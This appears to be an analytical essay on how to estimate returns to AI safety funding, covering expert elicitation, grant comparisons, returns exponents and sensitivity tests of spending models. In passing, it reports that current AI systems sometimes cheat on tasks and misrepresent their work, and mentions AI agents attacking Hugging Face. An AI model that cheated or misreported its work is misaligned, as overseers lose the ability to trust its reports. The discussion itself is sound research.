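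Individuals also contradicted themselves. One participant valued a document at twice a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at twice a fourth. Together these make the first worth 400 times the fourth, but he said 33 times when he compared the two directly. For another pair, one chain of comparisons gave a ratio of 10 and another gave 50,000. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) offers a statistical model for putting such data on a single scale. A model can average out random errors but not an error that all the participants share.

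For the second experiment, Sempere chose the nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. Six people he trusted estimated how much difference each grant had made. They first compared grants in pairs. Then they sorted the grants into categories, compared each with a reference grant, and compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. They gave most answers as 90 percent intervals.

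Five people used both methods on all nine grants, which gives 45 pairs of intervals. In 19 pairs, the two intervals did not overlap, so at least one of them must have missed the true value. That makes at least 19 misses among the 90 intervals, when well-calibrated people would have had about nine.

About a month later the participants discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again, and this time they largely agreed. For the first grant on the list, all six intervals included the values from 48 to 54, on a scale where the nine grants together were worth roughly 100. One of the six ran from 0.1 to 1,000, though, so it would overlap with almost any other estimate. Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy, since people may have learned from one another or given in to social pressure. He had also sent everyone a briefing that contained some of his own opinions.

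Before the discussion, one participant attributed 71 percent of the total value to one grant for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford University. That grant cost $429,770, roughly a tenth of the total funding. If a funder had known to make it first, the power formula would give η ≈ 0.15, about the value that Cook and Corlouer derived from the Pareto rule. But the participant judged with four years of hindsight, and η depends on which grants Open Philanthropy would have made in 2018 with a tenth of the budget.

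Sempere also valued the Oxford group GovAI by listing the steps through which it might help. He guessed a 12 percent chance of AGI before 2030, a 30 percent chance that such an AGI would come from Britain, and a 90 percent chance that, if it did, DeepMind would build it. He supposed that GovAI raised the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 percent, and calculated that it lowers existential risk by 0.081 percentage points. He mistakenly multiplied by the starting chance of 50 percent as well as by the five-point improvement, and the correct result is 0.16 points. When he replaced the guesses with ranges, he reported 0.52 points, but those ranges give a mean of about 0.05.

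Neither slip changes his conclusion that GovAI was an excellent opportunity. Readers can find both because he wrote down every step, which is an advantage over a bare "71 percent". But a modeller who copied his results would have included one error of a factor of two and another of a factor of ten.

### Average value, marginal value and the exponent

A funding model requires an exponent, and neither the survey nor the experiments measured one. In the basic model, spending x in a year yields progress A·x^η, where A is a constant that depends on the units. Three different quantities follow from this:

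total progress = A·x^η

average value of a dollar = A·x^(η−1)

marginal value of a dollar = η·A·x^(η−1)

Suppose the field spends $500 million this year and a grantmaker judges that one more million would buy one unit of progress. The average million then buys 3.3 units if η is 0.3 and 1.7 if η is 0.6. Her judgment is consistent with any positive η, because A can be set so that the marginal million buys one unit.

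A second judgment at a different level of spending settles the matter. If M₁ and M₂ are the marginal values at spending levels x₁ and x₂, then

η = 1 + ln(M₂/M₁) / ln(x₂/x₁)

If she thinks another $1 million would buy 0.38 units when the field already spends $2 billion, η is 0.3. If she thinks it would buy 0.57 units, η is 0.6.

This works only if she can judge the ratio well. If η is really 0.3 and her ratio is off by 20 percent in either direction, her answers give an η between 0.14 and 0.43, which is narrower than Cook's interval of 0.1 to 0.6. If she compares $500 million with only $1 billion, the same error gives anything from about zero to 0.56, so the two spending levels should be far apart. A tenfold error, which was common in the document comparisons, would move η by 1.7 even with the wider gap, making the estimate useless, since most people would place η between 0 and 1.

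The same person should judge both levels, because errors that affect both judgments equally cancel out. Both judgments should also refer to the same year. Comparing 2025 grants with 2026 grants would mix the effect of more money with the effects of everything else that had changed. For example, Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that progress in AI had given safety researchers better tools and increased the number of qualified people interested in the work.

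A simpler way to ask is what would happen to a year's progress if the field's budget changed.

| η | Budget halves | Budget doubles | Budget grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −7% | +7% | +26% |
| 0.3 | −19% | +23% | +100% |
| 0.6 | −34% | +52% | +298% |
| 1 | −50% | +100% | +900% |

A grantmaker can answer this question without knowing what an exponent is. If her answers for halving spending and for increasing it tenfold fall in different rows, she doesn't believe that returns follow a single power of spending, which the modeller should also know.

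### Grants two to five times as cost-effective

Coefficient Giving has published one explicit statement about marginal value, an October 2025 claim that it could typically direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety funding of Good Ventures, its main partner. It showed no calculation but gave four reasons. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some promising groups, such as certain conservative policy organisations. Many grantees, especially in policy, need money from several sources to be credible or independent. New donors might notice opportunities that the largest funder has missed. The field as a whole is also short of money.

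Its second reason partly depends on matching. Some grantees want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures, so an outside dollar can allow Good Ventures to give another. Suppose a dollar to such a grantee does v times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar elsewhere. The outside dollar then adds v, and moving the Good Ventures dollar to the grantee adds v − 1, for a total of 2v − 1. This makes the outside dollar twice as effective as Good Ventures' marginal dollar if v is 1.5, and five times as effective if v is 3. The match adds nothing if v is 1.

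The claim compares two donors at the same total level of spending. Even if doubling the field's budget doubled its progress, a conservative think tank could benefit more from a conservative donor's dollar than from another donor's, so the ratio can't be used to estimate η. The claim is relevant to the single pot of capital in Cook and Corlouer's model, because it implies that dollars from different donors aren't interchangeable. It also applies to the opportunities that advisers could find in late 2025, and a donor with several billion dollars might use up the best of those within a year.

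The difference between average and marginal value also affects how Coefficient Giving works. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and that many of its best grants were far above its usual bar because staff had first recruited a founder or helped build the organisation they funded. A modeller who assumed the next dollar would do as much good as those grants would greatly overestimate what more money can do.

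### Talent as the limit

The safety leaders who met in February 2026 broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talent, not money. The summit's organisers drew this conclusion from attendees' memos, so it includes no percentage or exponent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of material published on the subject by late April 2026, found many gaps, and often the only available sources were outdated or unreliable.

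If the leaders are right, a smooth curve with one exponent may have the wrong shape. For example, if ten grantmakers could each place $30 million a year well, and every well-placed dollar bought the same progress, then progress would rise in proportion to funding up to $300 million a year. Beyond that, more money would buy nothing until someone hired an eleventh grantmaker, so an exponent of 0.3 would not describe either part of the curve.

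Coefficient Giving's hiring post from spring 2026, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes something close to this. According to the post, a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and if the organisation hires one person fewer, the money usually stays in an account for another year. In the comments, a reader who had done temporary grantmaking for another fund was puzzled because he could immediately name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million. The author replied that such groups may be looking for other funders, waiting for someone to investigate them, or able to spend the money usefully but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's current bar.

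That last reason describes diminishing returns, since the next dollar would still do some good. It also makes grantmakers' judgments hard to use as inputs to a timing model, which is supposed to work out whether to spend now or wait. A funder that turns down useful grants because it expects better ones later has already taken a position on that question. If the modeler infers low returns from the rejected grants, they mistake the funder's view about timing for a fact about research.

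Money can still be useful when talent is scarce, because it can pay for training. If a researcher really is worth $125,000 and a place at MATS costs $20,000 to $25,000, funding more places is an excellent use of money. The returns take longer to arrive, however, and Cook and Corlouer's fixed exponent, which treats each year separately, leaves out that delay.

### Structured elicitation

Specialists in risk analysis have more thorough methods for questioning experts than a web form. They collect separate judgments before any discussion, ask for written reasons, and train people to state probabilities. Open Philanthropy credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with showing that selecting good forecasters, training them and combining their forecasts can all improve accuracy. Sempere's participants made separate judgments before they talked, and the blogger supplied written definitions and a comprehension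 check. But neither Sempere nor the blogger tested how well the respondents could judge similar quantities.

Roger Cooke, a Dutch-based mathematician and risk analyst, developed a method based on such a test. Each expert answers both the questions of interest and test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If she is well calibrated, about 5 percent of the true answers will fall below her lowest figure, 45 percent in each of the two middle bands and 5 percent above her highest figure.

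Her calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would stray at least as far from those proportions by chance. Suppose there are 20 test questions. An expert scores 1 if the true answers divide 1, 9, 9 and 1 among her four bands. If they divide 4, 6, 6 and 4, eight fall outside her intervals instead of two, and she scores about 0.006. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's intervals are to get her weight, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving very wide intervals. Experts who score too low on calibration often get no weight. If both experts here gave equally narrow intervals, the first would get about 170 times the weight of the second.

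A modeller could use consistency as an easier substitute for test questions. In the grants experiment, one participant's two methods gave non-overlapping intervals for one of nine grants, and another's did so for six. But people who give wide intervals will tend to look more consistent, and someone whose two methods agree can still be wrong.

### Test questions for safety research

Grantmakers already make checkable predictions. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reviewed 2,850 predictions that Open Philanthropy staff had attached to grants across all their cause areas. Staff had scored 743 of them as true or false. A typical prediction gave a 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in two more countries by a certain date. The average Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.217. A perfect forecaster would have scored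 zero, and someone who said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.250.

The staff were reasonably calibrated, except that events to which they gave more than a 90 percent chance happened only slightly more than half the time, and there were just eight such predictions. They were weaker at distinguishing things that would happen from things that wouldn't. On a measure of this called resolution, they scored 0.037 out of a possible 0.25.

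Prieto's finding of low resolution is weak evidence that the exponent η is higher than the Pareto rule suggests, since η is low only if grantmakers can pick out the best projects in advance. The evidence is weak because the staff made most of these predictions in seconds or minutes, about milestones rather than value, and only for grants they had already decided to recommend. They also usually scored their own predictions.

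Milestones have known answers, which makes them usable in Cooke's method, but they are a long way from the question. Someone may predict hiring well and have no idea how much safety progress a second billion dollars would buy. Better test questions would resemble η more closely. A few are possible:

- A training programme could admit applicants near its cutoff by lottery, and experts could predict how many more of those admitted work in AI safety two years later. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni do, but without a comparison group that figure can't reveal how many would have done so anyway.
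- Before researchers publish a test of a safety technique, experts could predict how much it reduces some harmful behaviour in a named AI model.
- A funder could give similar teams different budgets for the same measurable task, and experts could predict how much further the richer teams get. This comes closest to η, although only for tasks whose progress someone can measure.

All of these take time. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had results for only 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. Long-range forecasts are even harder to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) found that past forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to judge. Forecasters who score well on short-run test questions might not be accurate about AGI, since short-run accuracy had no clear link to views of long-run risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

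### Funders and grantees as judges

Most people who know enough to estimate returns to safety spending also have a stake in the estimate. Coefficient Giving made its claim about outside donors in an article that invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. The post about the shortage of grantmakers was a job advertisement. The commenter who defended the value of an additional MATS place wrote as a member of the MATS team. They may all be right, and each probably knows more than an outsider.

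Dependence on one funder makes independent judges harder to find. After AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood Research was one of the two main outside groups OpenAI turned to. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still finances it. A survey that excluded everyone with such ties would lose many of the best-informed people.

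Respondents also have different financial interests in the answer. A researcher who lives on grants benefits if donors believe that more money would bring much more progress. A large funder looking for partners benefits if those partners believe their money goes especially far, and may be willing to admit that its own marginal grants are weaker. People whose organisations already have enough money lose little by saying that talent is the real problem. A modeller could record who pays each respondent and check whether the answers differ by source of income, but can't correct for these interests by lowering every estimate by the same amount. The blogger who ran the grantmaking survey compared policy people with technical people, but did not report a comparison of funders with grantees.

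## Returns and difficulty inferred from theory and other research fields

A modeller who distrusts experts with a stake in the answer can look for other evidence about returns and difficulty. Theory suggests how the chance of solving a problem should rise with effort when nobody knows how hard it is. Economists have studied how research output responds to effort in fields where progress is easier to count, such as computer chips and medicines.

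### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how to set priorities among problems whose difficulty nobody can guess even to within a factor of ten. His examples include economical nuclear fusion, the Goldbach conjecture and a precise description of human values. He assumes that each problem has a threshold of effort, D, that solves it completely, and that any less achieves nothing.

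Suppose someone believes only that D lies between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. If she has no reason to favour one order of magnitude over another, D is as likely to lie between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. The chance that a total effort of z is enough is then the share of the logarithmic scale that z has covered:

P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

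Each doubling of total spending z adds the same amount, ln 2 / ln(y/x), so the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to z.

If the field has already spent z and the problem remains unsolved, D must be larger than z. She removes the smaller values and rescales the rest. The chance that multiplying total effort by k will solve the problem, as long as kz is no more than y, becomes

P(D ≤ kz, given D > z) = ln k / ln(y/z)

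The chance of success does not depend on the lower bound. With $1 billion spent and an upper bound of $10 trillion, the next doubling of spending has a chance of success of ln 2 / ln 10,000, or 7.5 percent. With an upper bound of $100 billion, the chance is 15 percent.

| Total effort rises from $1bn to | Upper bound $100bn | Upper bound $10tn |
|---|---|---|
| $2bn | 15% | 7.5% |
| $4bn | 30% | 15% |
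| $10bn | 50% | 25% |
| $100bn | 100% | 50% |

The modeller now has to guess the upper bound instead of the returns to effort. An error in this guess matters less, since a hundredfold change in the bound only halves the chance here. Guessing a bound still requires the strong assumption that spending y is certain to work. Someone who sees a one in five chance that no amount of money would be enough should multiply every figure in the table by 0.8.

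If the field had spent $1 billion before 2026, the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects funders to give that year would have an 11 percent chance of solving the problem under the higher bound and a 23 percent chance under the lower one. A reader who finds this far too optimistic for one year of grants has reason to reject the bounds or the argument. Jones would presumably agree that it is too optimistic, because his baseline puts the cost of halving the avoidable risk at $29 trillion, well outside both ranges.

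Cotton-Barratt also gives a version without an upper bound, the Pareto distribution, in which another dollar solves the problem with probability a/z. Setting the constant a to about 0.11 gives the next doubling of spending a 7.5 percent chance of solving the problem, and 0.23 gives it 15 percent. He thought people would find it easier to judge a range of difficulties than the value of a.

### Where the logarithm fails

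Removing the values of D below z makes sense only if people would have recognised success. Nobody can yet recognise success in AI safety, and the research done so far might already be enough. If those values are kept, the lower bound matters again. If D could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, a field that has spent $1 billion has a one in three chance of having done enough. Cook and Corlouer put that chance at 10 percent for their medium level of difficulty, which would require a lower bound of about $360 million with the same upper bound.

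When a problem has several necessary parts, returns rise at first, as they do at the bottom of Cook and Corlouer's S-curve. Safe AGI might require both a way to detect deception by AI systems and a way to get companies to use it. Suppose the two parts are independent, and funders have spent $1 billion on each without success and think each could cost up to $10 trillion. Doubling the spending on both gives each part a 7.5 percent chance of being solved, but the chance of solving both is only 0.6 percent. A second doubling raises that to 2.3 percent, adding about three times as much as the first.

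Cotton-Barratt notes other exceptions. If a project includes 1,000 units of routine work as well as an unsolved puzzle, no budget below 1,000 units can succeed. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, much of the probability belongs at 100,000.

The most serious gap for a funding model is that the formula counts total effort and ignores when the work is done. Suppose a research programme consists of five two-year experiments, each designed using the results of the one before. The programme takes ten years whatever its budget, so if AGI arrives in six years, an extra billion dollars this year won't help finish it in time. The returns exponent η is meant to capture such losses from spending quickly. The logarithm describes how success depends on the accumulated stock of research, so it can replace the S-curve, but the modeller still needs another source for η.

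Replacing the curve can change the spending schedule a great deal. In the earlier two-period example, unspent money grows by half. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving early, η is 1, and success is proportional to research, a saved unit is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 units spent now, so the funder should save all 100. If success instead rises with the logarithm of total effort, and others have already spent 10 units, the funder should spend 56 units in the first period, because an early AGI would arrive when little research exists and another unit raises the chance of success most.

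### Guesses inside the theory

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this reasoning to compare safety work aimed at AGI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AGI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). With logarithmic returns, a unit of work is worth less in a scenario where many other people will also have worked on the problem. The value of work on the soon scenario, relative to the later one, is

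(probability, soon ÷ later) × (relevance of present work, soon ÷ later) × (total effort by the deadline, later ÷ soon)

He collected estimates from researchers at his institute.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon ÷ later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the deadline, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
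| Effort up to 2015, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With the median values, work on the soon scenario is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later one. He also tried a model in which work attracts more work, so that a field 1 percent larger today stays 1 percent larger. This model uses only the first and last rows, which give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable.

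The first model's result would be 0.12 with the lowest estimate in every row and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one colleague's numbers to another's could reverse the conclusion. His theory determined how to combine the inputs, but the inputs were guesses by a handful of colleagues.

One of these medians, the probability ratio of 0.22, is out of date. The AI-safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033, which falls inside the 2015 paper's soon period. If they are right, the ratio should be at least 1. With the other medians unchanged, work on the soon scenario would be at least 15 times as valuable in the first model and at least 3 times as valuable in the second.

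### From one problem to a whole field

Cotton-Barratt argued in a companion essay that the total returns to a research field, which contains many problems, should be roughly logarithmic too. He assumed that the problems' difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest problems would then solve about the same number at each order of magnitude of difficulty, with each set costing ten times as much as the one before.

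Poor judgment about projects has surprisingly little effect on how quickly returns diminish. If researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once, they still solve the easy ones first. Cotton-Barratt simulated this with 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. Increasing effort from 200 units to 1,000 cut the value of an extra unit to about a quarter, compared with a fifth under a logarithmic law. In the earlier example of a grantmaker choosing blindly among 100 projects, returns did not diminish at all because every project cost the same. A low exponent can therefore come from differences in project costs as well as from skill at choosing projects.

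The approximation gets worse as a field runs out of problems. In the same simulation, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of an extra unit by a factor of 1.4, not the predicted 2. The approximation also fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others, which many safety researchers might say of a solution to alignment.

In support of the law, Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that scientific fields produce first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while their resources grow exponentially. Drug research looks similar, since approvals of new medicines in the United States rose roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially. Scannell, writing for the OECD, estimates that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It has recovered modestly since, partly because companies turned to rarer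 diseases, so each new drug has fewer eligible patients. Counting drugs misses that change, and counting safety papers could mislead in the same way.

In one of the studies Cotton-Barratt cites, Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. He found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. If progress grows with the square root of total effort, doubling effort raises progress by 41 percent. AI safety is a new field by most standards, so the finding would favour the square root, but Cotton-Barratt doubted that counting leading contributors measures progress well.

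### Why research productivity does not give η

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published the best-known measurements in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and report falling research productivity across industries, products and firms.

A modeller might take the factor of 18 as a sign that η is low. But two different things can lower research productivity, and economists give each its own exponent:

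dA/dt = S^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and S is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts or can't divide up the work. The exponent β is above zero if each further *percentage* improvement gets harder as technology advances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the two effects in the same way. Apart from the loss of old research, Cook and Corlouer's research equation is also the same, with η in place of λ and α_R, the effect of existing research on new research, in place of 1 − β.

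The chip record fixes only the ratio between the two exponents. Suppose, as a round figure, that density doubled 20 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Growth stayed constant, so the extra researchers must exactly have offset the extra difficulty:

λ · ln 18 = β · 20 · ln 2

This gives β = 0.21λ, so β is 0.21 if λ is 1 and 0.06 if λ is 0.3. Both pairs fit the record perfectly, but doubling the budget would speed up the work by 100 percent under the first pair and 23 percent under the second.

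The units cause a further problem. A β of 0.21 corresponds to an α_R of 0.79, which means that existing research makes new research much *more* productive in absolute terms, even though ideas in the same record get harder to find in percentage terms. Percentages are meaningful for chip density because it has a natural unit, but Cook and Corlouer measure safety research in semi-arbitrary units, so nobody can say whether α_R = 0 already includes the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured.

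### Patents as a closer analogue

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the decline in research productivity. Studies of this decline usually measure research productivity as economic growth divided by research effort, which assumes that new ideas turn into growth at a constant rate. Fort and colleagues used records for all US firms with employees to separate the step from research to ideas from the step from ideas to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose from 1977 to 2017, while firms' growth, after accounting for their patents, fell.

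Their data also include a measure close to η. When the same firm raised its research spending by 1 percent, its patents rose by 0.26 percent at the start of the period and by 0.48 percent at the end. Doubling spending would yield about 20 percent more patents at the first rate and 39 percent more at the second. Cook's interval for safety research, 0.1 to 0.6, contains both 0.26 and 0.48, and his guess of 0.3 falls between them.

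This is the most useful number from another field, but it is still weak support. Fort and colleagues say their estimates are not causal, and a firm may raise its research budget because it has found something promising. The exponent for one firm can also differ from the exponent for a whole field. A company that hires ten more chemists may win patents that a rival would otherwise have won, which raises its own count but not the total. But its work may also help rivals in ways its own patents don't show. A funding model that treats all safety donors as one funder needs the exponent for the whole field.

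The exponent nearly doubled over four decades, which also counts against a model that keeps η fixed. Nothing in the data suggests that η should stay constant in a field whose expected giving tripled in a single year.

### Estimates for AI research

AI software research seems to be the field closest to AI safety research, since many of the same people could do either. Researchers can measure its progress by how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

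In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use such records to ask what would happen once AI systems do all AI research. They cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, the "returns to research effort" (λ/β in the notation above), which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers S grows in step with A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β). Progress then speeds up by itself when λ is larger than β, that is, when r is above 1. If r stayed at the estimated levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

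An r of 1.5, like the chip record, does not determine λ by itself. It is equally consistent with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2 or with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. A modeller who entered 1.5 as η would be assuming that doubling a year's spending nearly triples that year's progress.

The estimates are imprecise even in this well-measured field. Chan and colleagues describe the data as limited and the modelling assumptions as stylised, and they can't tell whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in a widely used index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the figure since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent. To improve on it, they would need information from AI companies on how fast algorithms improve inside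 the companies, how the companies divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

Several differences make it doubtful that the exponents carry over to safety. AI developers can test within days whether a new algorithm is faster. A safety method that succeeds on current models may fail on later ones, and nobody can find out until those models exist. The safety problem also changes as capabilities advance, whereas chip designers work toward a fixed target. Finally, the fields with good records are those where progress could be counted, which may be why they used so much money productively.

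### What happened to energy forecasts

Energy research comes closest to a test of expert judgment about research spending. Research teams in the United States and Europe have asked specialists what technologies such as solar panels and nuclear plants will cost in a future year under several levels of public research funding. Modellers feed the answers, usually given as ranges, into simulations of the energy system. They then calculate how much society saves at each level of funding and look for the budget at which the last dollar of research saves society one dollar.

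In an invented example, a government spends $1 billion on solar research, and an expert expects electricity from new panels to cost $60 per megawatt-hour. She expects $54 if the budget doubles and $45 if it rises tenfold. If the country will buy a billion megawatt-hours, doubling the budget costs $1 billion and saves $6 billion. Raising it further, to ten times the original, costs another $8 billion and saves another $9 billion, so the second increase is also worth making, but by only $1 billion.

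Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, later compared such expert forecasts with what technologies actually cost. They also tested forecasts that extended past trends, for instance by assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production, and these did better overall. Nearly all forecasts of both kinds were too pessimistic, and the researchers suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector.

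The result is discouraging for setting η by asking experts. These experts specialized in established technologies and had decades of prices to study, yet their forecasts were less accurate than simple trend lines. Trend lines aren't available in AI safety, because nobody has a series of progress measurements to extend.

The comparison also tests less than a budget model needs. In the invented example, the recommended budget depends on the savings, which are the gaps between $60, $54 and $45. If every figure is $10 too high, the expert looks badly wrong, but the savings are the same. If she is right that the cost will be $60, the other two figures may still be far off. A government chooses only one budget, so only one of her three forecasts can be checked against an outcome.

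### AI systems as safety researchers

Cook chose his exponent in 2022 for funding that mostly paid people. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working autonomously have since produced better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. A result on one problem is weak evidence for setting any number, but AI's role in research is growing fast. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

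Cheap AI labour could raise or lower η. It would raise η by letting funders buy more research without waiting for a training programme to produce more graduates. But a thousand copies of one model may try the same ideas and overlook the same things, which would lower η. Chan and colleagues' reasons for diminishing returns include duplicated effort and work that is hard to divide.

Even if η stays the same, each dollar may buy more work later, which strengthens the case for waiting. In the two-period example, suppose that early AGI has a 50 percent chance and a dollar in the second period buys ten times as much work as a dollar in the first. The best first-period spending, out of 100 units, changes as follows.

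| η | Without cheaper research | With research ten times cheaper later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 69 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 75 | 9 |

A funder who enters the wrong η from this range misses the best first-period figure by at most 8 units without automation, but can miss it by more than 50 with automation. A guess at this exponent that was fairly harmless in 2022 could therefore determine the whole schedule if AI takes over most safety research before AGI arrives.

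A tenfold gain is probably too generous, because people still have to check the results. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that using AI reliably to oversee other AI remains unsolved. If a fifth of safety research is checking that only people can do, making the rest ten times cheaper makes safety research only 3.6 times cheaper overall. The best first-period spending then rises from 9 units to 31 when η is 0.6, and from 46 to 57 when it is 0.3. The modeller therefore also has to guess what share of safety research people will still have to do.

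## Computational tests of how much the guesses matter

Modellers who cannot check their inputs against facts can still test how much the answer depends on them. Changing one input at a time shows which guesses move the recommendation, and in which direction. Drawing all the inputs at random shows how the model behaves when several guesses are wrong together, and lets the modeller look for a plan that does well on average. A value-of-information calculation estimates what a funder would gain by learning an input's true value before spending. When nobody can put probabilities on the inputs, a regret calculation looks for the plan that would fall least short of the best choice in its worst case. All of these tests assume that the model's equations are right.

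### One input at a time

Cook and Corlouer re-solved their model with different values for several inputs, leaving everything else at Cook's guesses.

| Input | Values tried | Effect on the best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 0.5%, 2%, 5% a year | A higher rate calls for more spending now |
| Growth of capital | 5%; 10% falling to 5%; 20% falling to 8.5% | Slower growth calls for slower spending |
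| Returns exponents for research and influence | 0.15 and 0.1; 0.3 and 0.2; 0.45 and 0.3 | Higher exponents call for faster spending |
| Effect of existing research on new research, α_R | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | Both −0.5 and 0.5 call for faster spending than 0 |
| How well research can replace influence, ρ | −10, 0.001, 0.3, 1 | At −10 the funder spends fast to build up influence; at 1 nearly all spending goes to research |
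| Fire alarm before AGI | None; 10% of the money over six months; 20% over a year | An alarm calls for faster spending beforehand |

The result for α_R shows why inputs should be tested in both directions. Cook set α_R to zero to avoid taking a position, yet zero gives the slowest spending of the three values tested. Someone who thinks −0.5 and 0.5 are equally likely therefore probably has reason to spend faster than the best guess implies, even though the average of those two values is also zero.

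Changing one input at a time from the best guesses is also likely to miss effects that need several inputs to change together. With a median AGI arrival date of 2030, fast spending is almost always the best strategy in the model. Cook and Corlouer found an exception by combining a 0.1 percent chance of success today with a discount rate of 0.5 percent and a ρ of 0.8. The funder then saves despite expecting AGI soon, because success is very unlikely in the next few years but achievable if AGI comes late. In the opposite exception, with a 2050 median, she spends fast if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either decays quickly or soon becomes expensive.

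Changing one number can also change more than the modeller intends, so Gan refits his model each time. When he lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 36 months, he resets the hazard so that full-speed development still carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and a 12-month pause still lowers it to 40 percent. Otherwise the test would have mixed the effect of a longer takeoff with that of a different total risk. After refitting, the customer share at which the two sources of safety compute are equally good moves only from 63.5 to 60.9 percent.

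The same procedure shows that the exponent relating the speed of capability research to its compute does matter. Gan assumes an exponent of 0.5, meaning that research speeds up with the square root of its compute. If the exponent is below 0.31, taking compute from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers, regardless of how much of the freed compute customers can use. If it is above 0.85, taking compute from customers loses less value, even when they can use none of the freed compute.

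### One plan for every draw

In late November 2022 Cook added a simulation to the model he had built with Corlouer. Each draw from his distributions describes a possible world, with its own timelines, difficulty, returns and growth of capital. For each spending plan, the program calculates the discounted chance of success in every draw and averages the results. A funder who has to act without knowing which draw is closest to the truth should want the plan with the highest average.

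Among plans that spend a constant share of capital forever, split equally between research and influence, the best spent 4 to 6 percent a year. When the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan spent about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent afterwards. These rates are all below the 12 percent a year that Cook and Corlouer recommend until 2030 for medium difficulty and a 2040 median. Part of the gap comes from using simpler plans, since a constant rate has to suit the 2060s as well as the 2020s. The simulation also lets capital fall in bad years, unlike the original model.

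The simulation also treats the fire alarm differently. In the single-input runs, including an alarm raised the best rate of spending before it. Cook expected the opposite in the simulation, where removing the alarm would probably raise the best rate. The likely reason is that extra money achieves less after the alarm in the single-input runs. Those runs used a returns exponent of 0.05 for late research, so having ten times as much money left adds only 12 percent to what the funder can do. The simulation used the same exponents before and after the alarm, which gives a funder more reason to keep money in reserve.

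Cook called these results preliminary because they came from few samples, and the figures do look slightly noisy. The best single rate was 6 percent or lower, though one would usually expect it to fall between the best early rate (8 percent) and the best late rate (6 percent).

### Averages of separate answers

Jones solved the model separately for each of his ten million random draws, as if society knew every input exactly. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the draws and zero in 33.1 percent.

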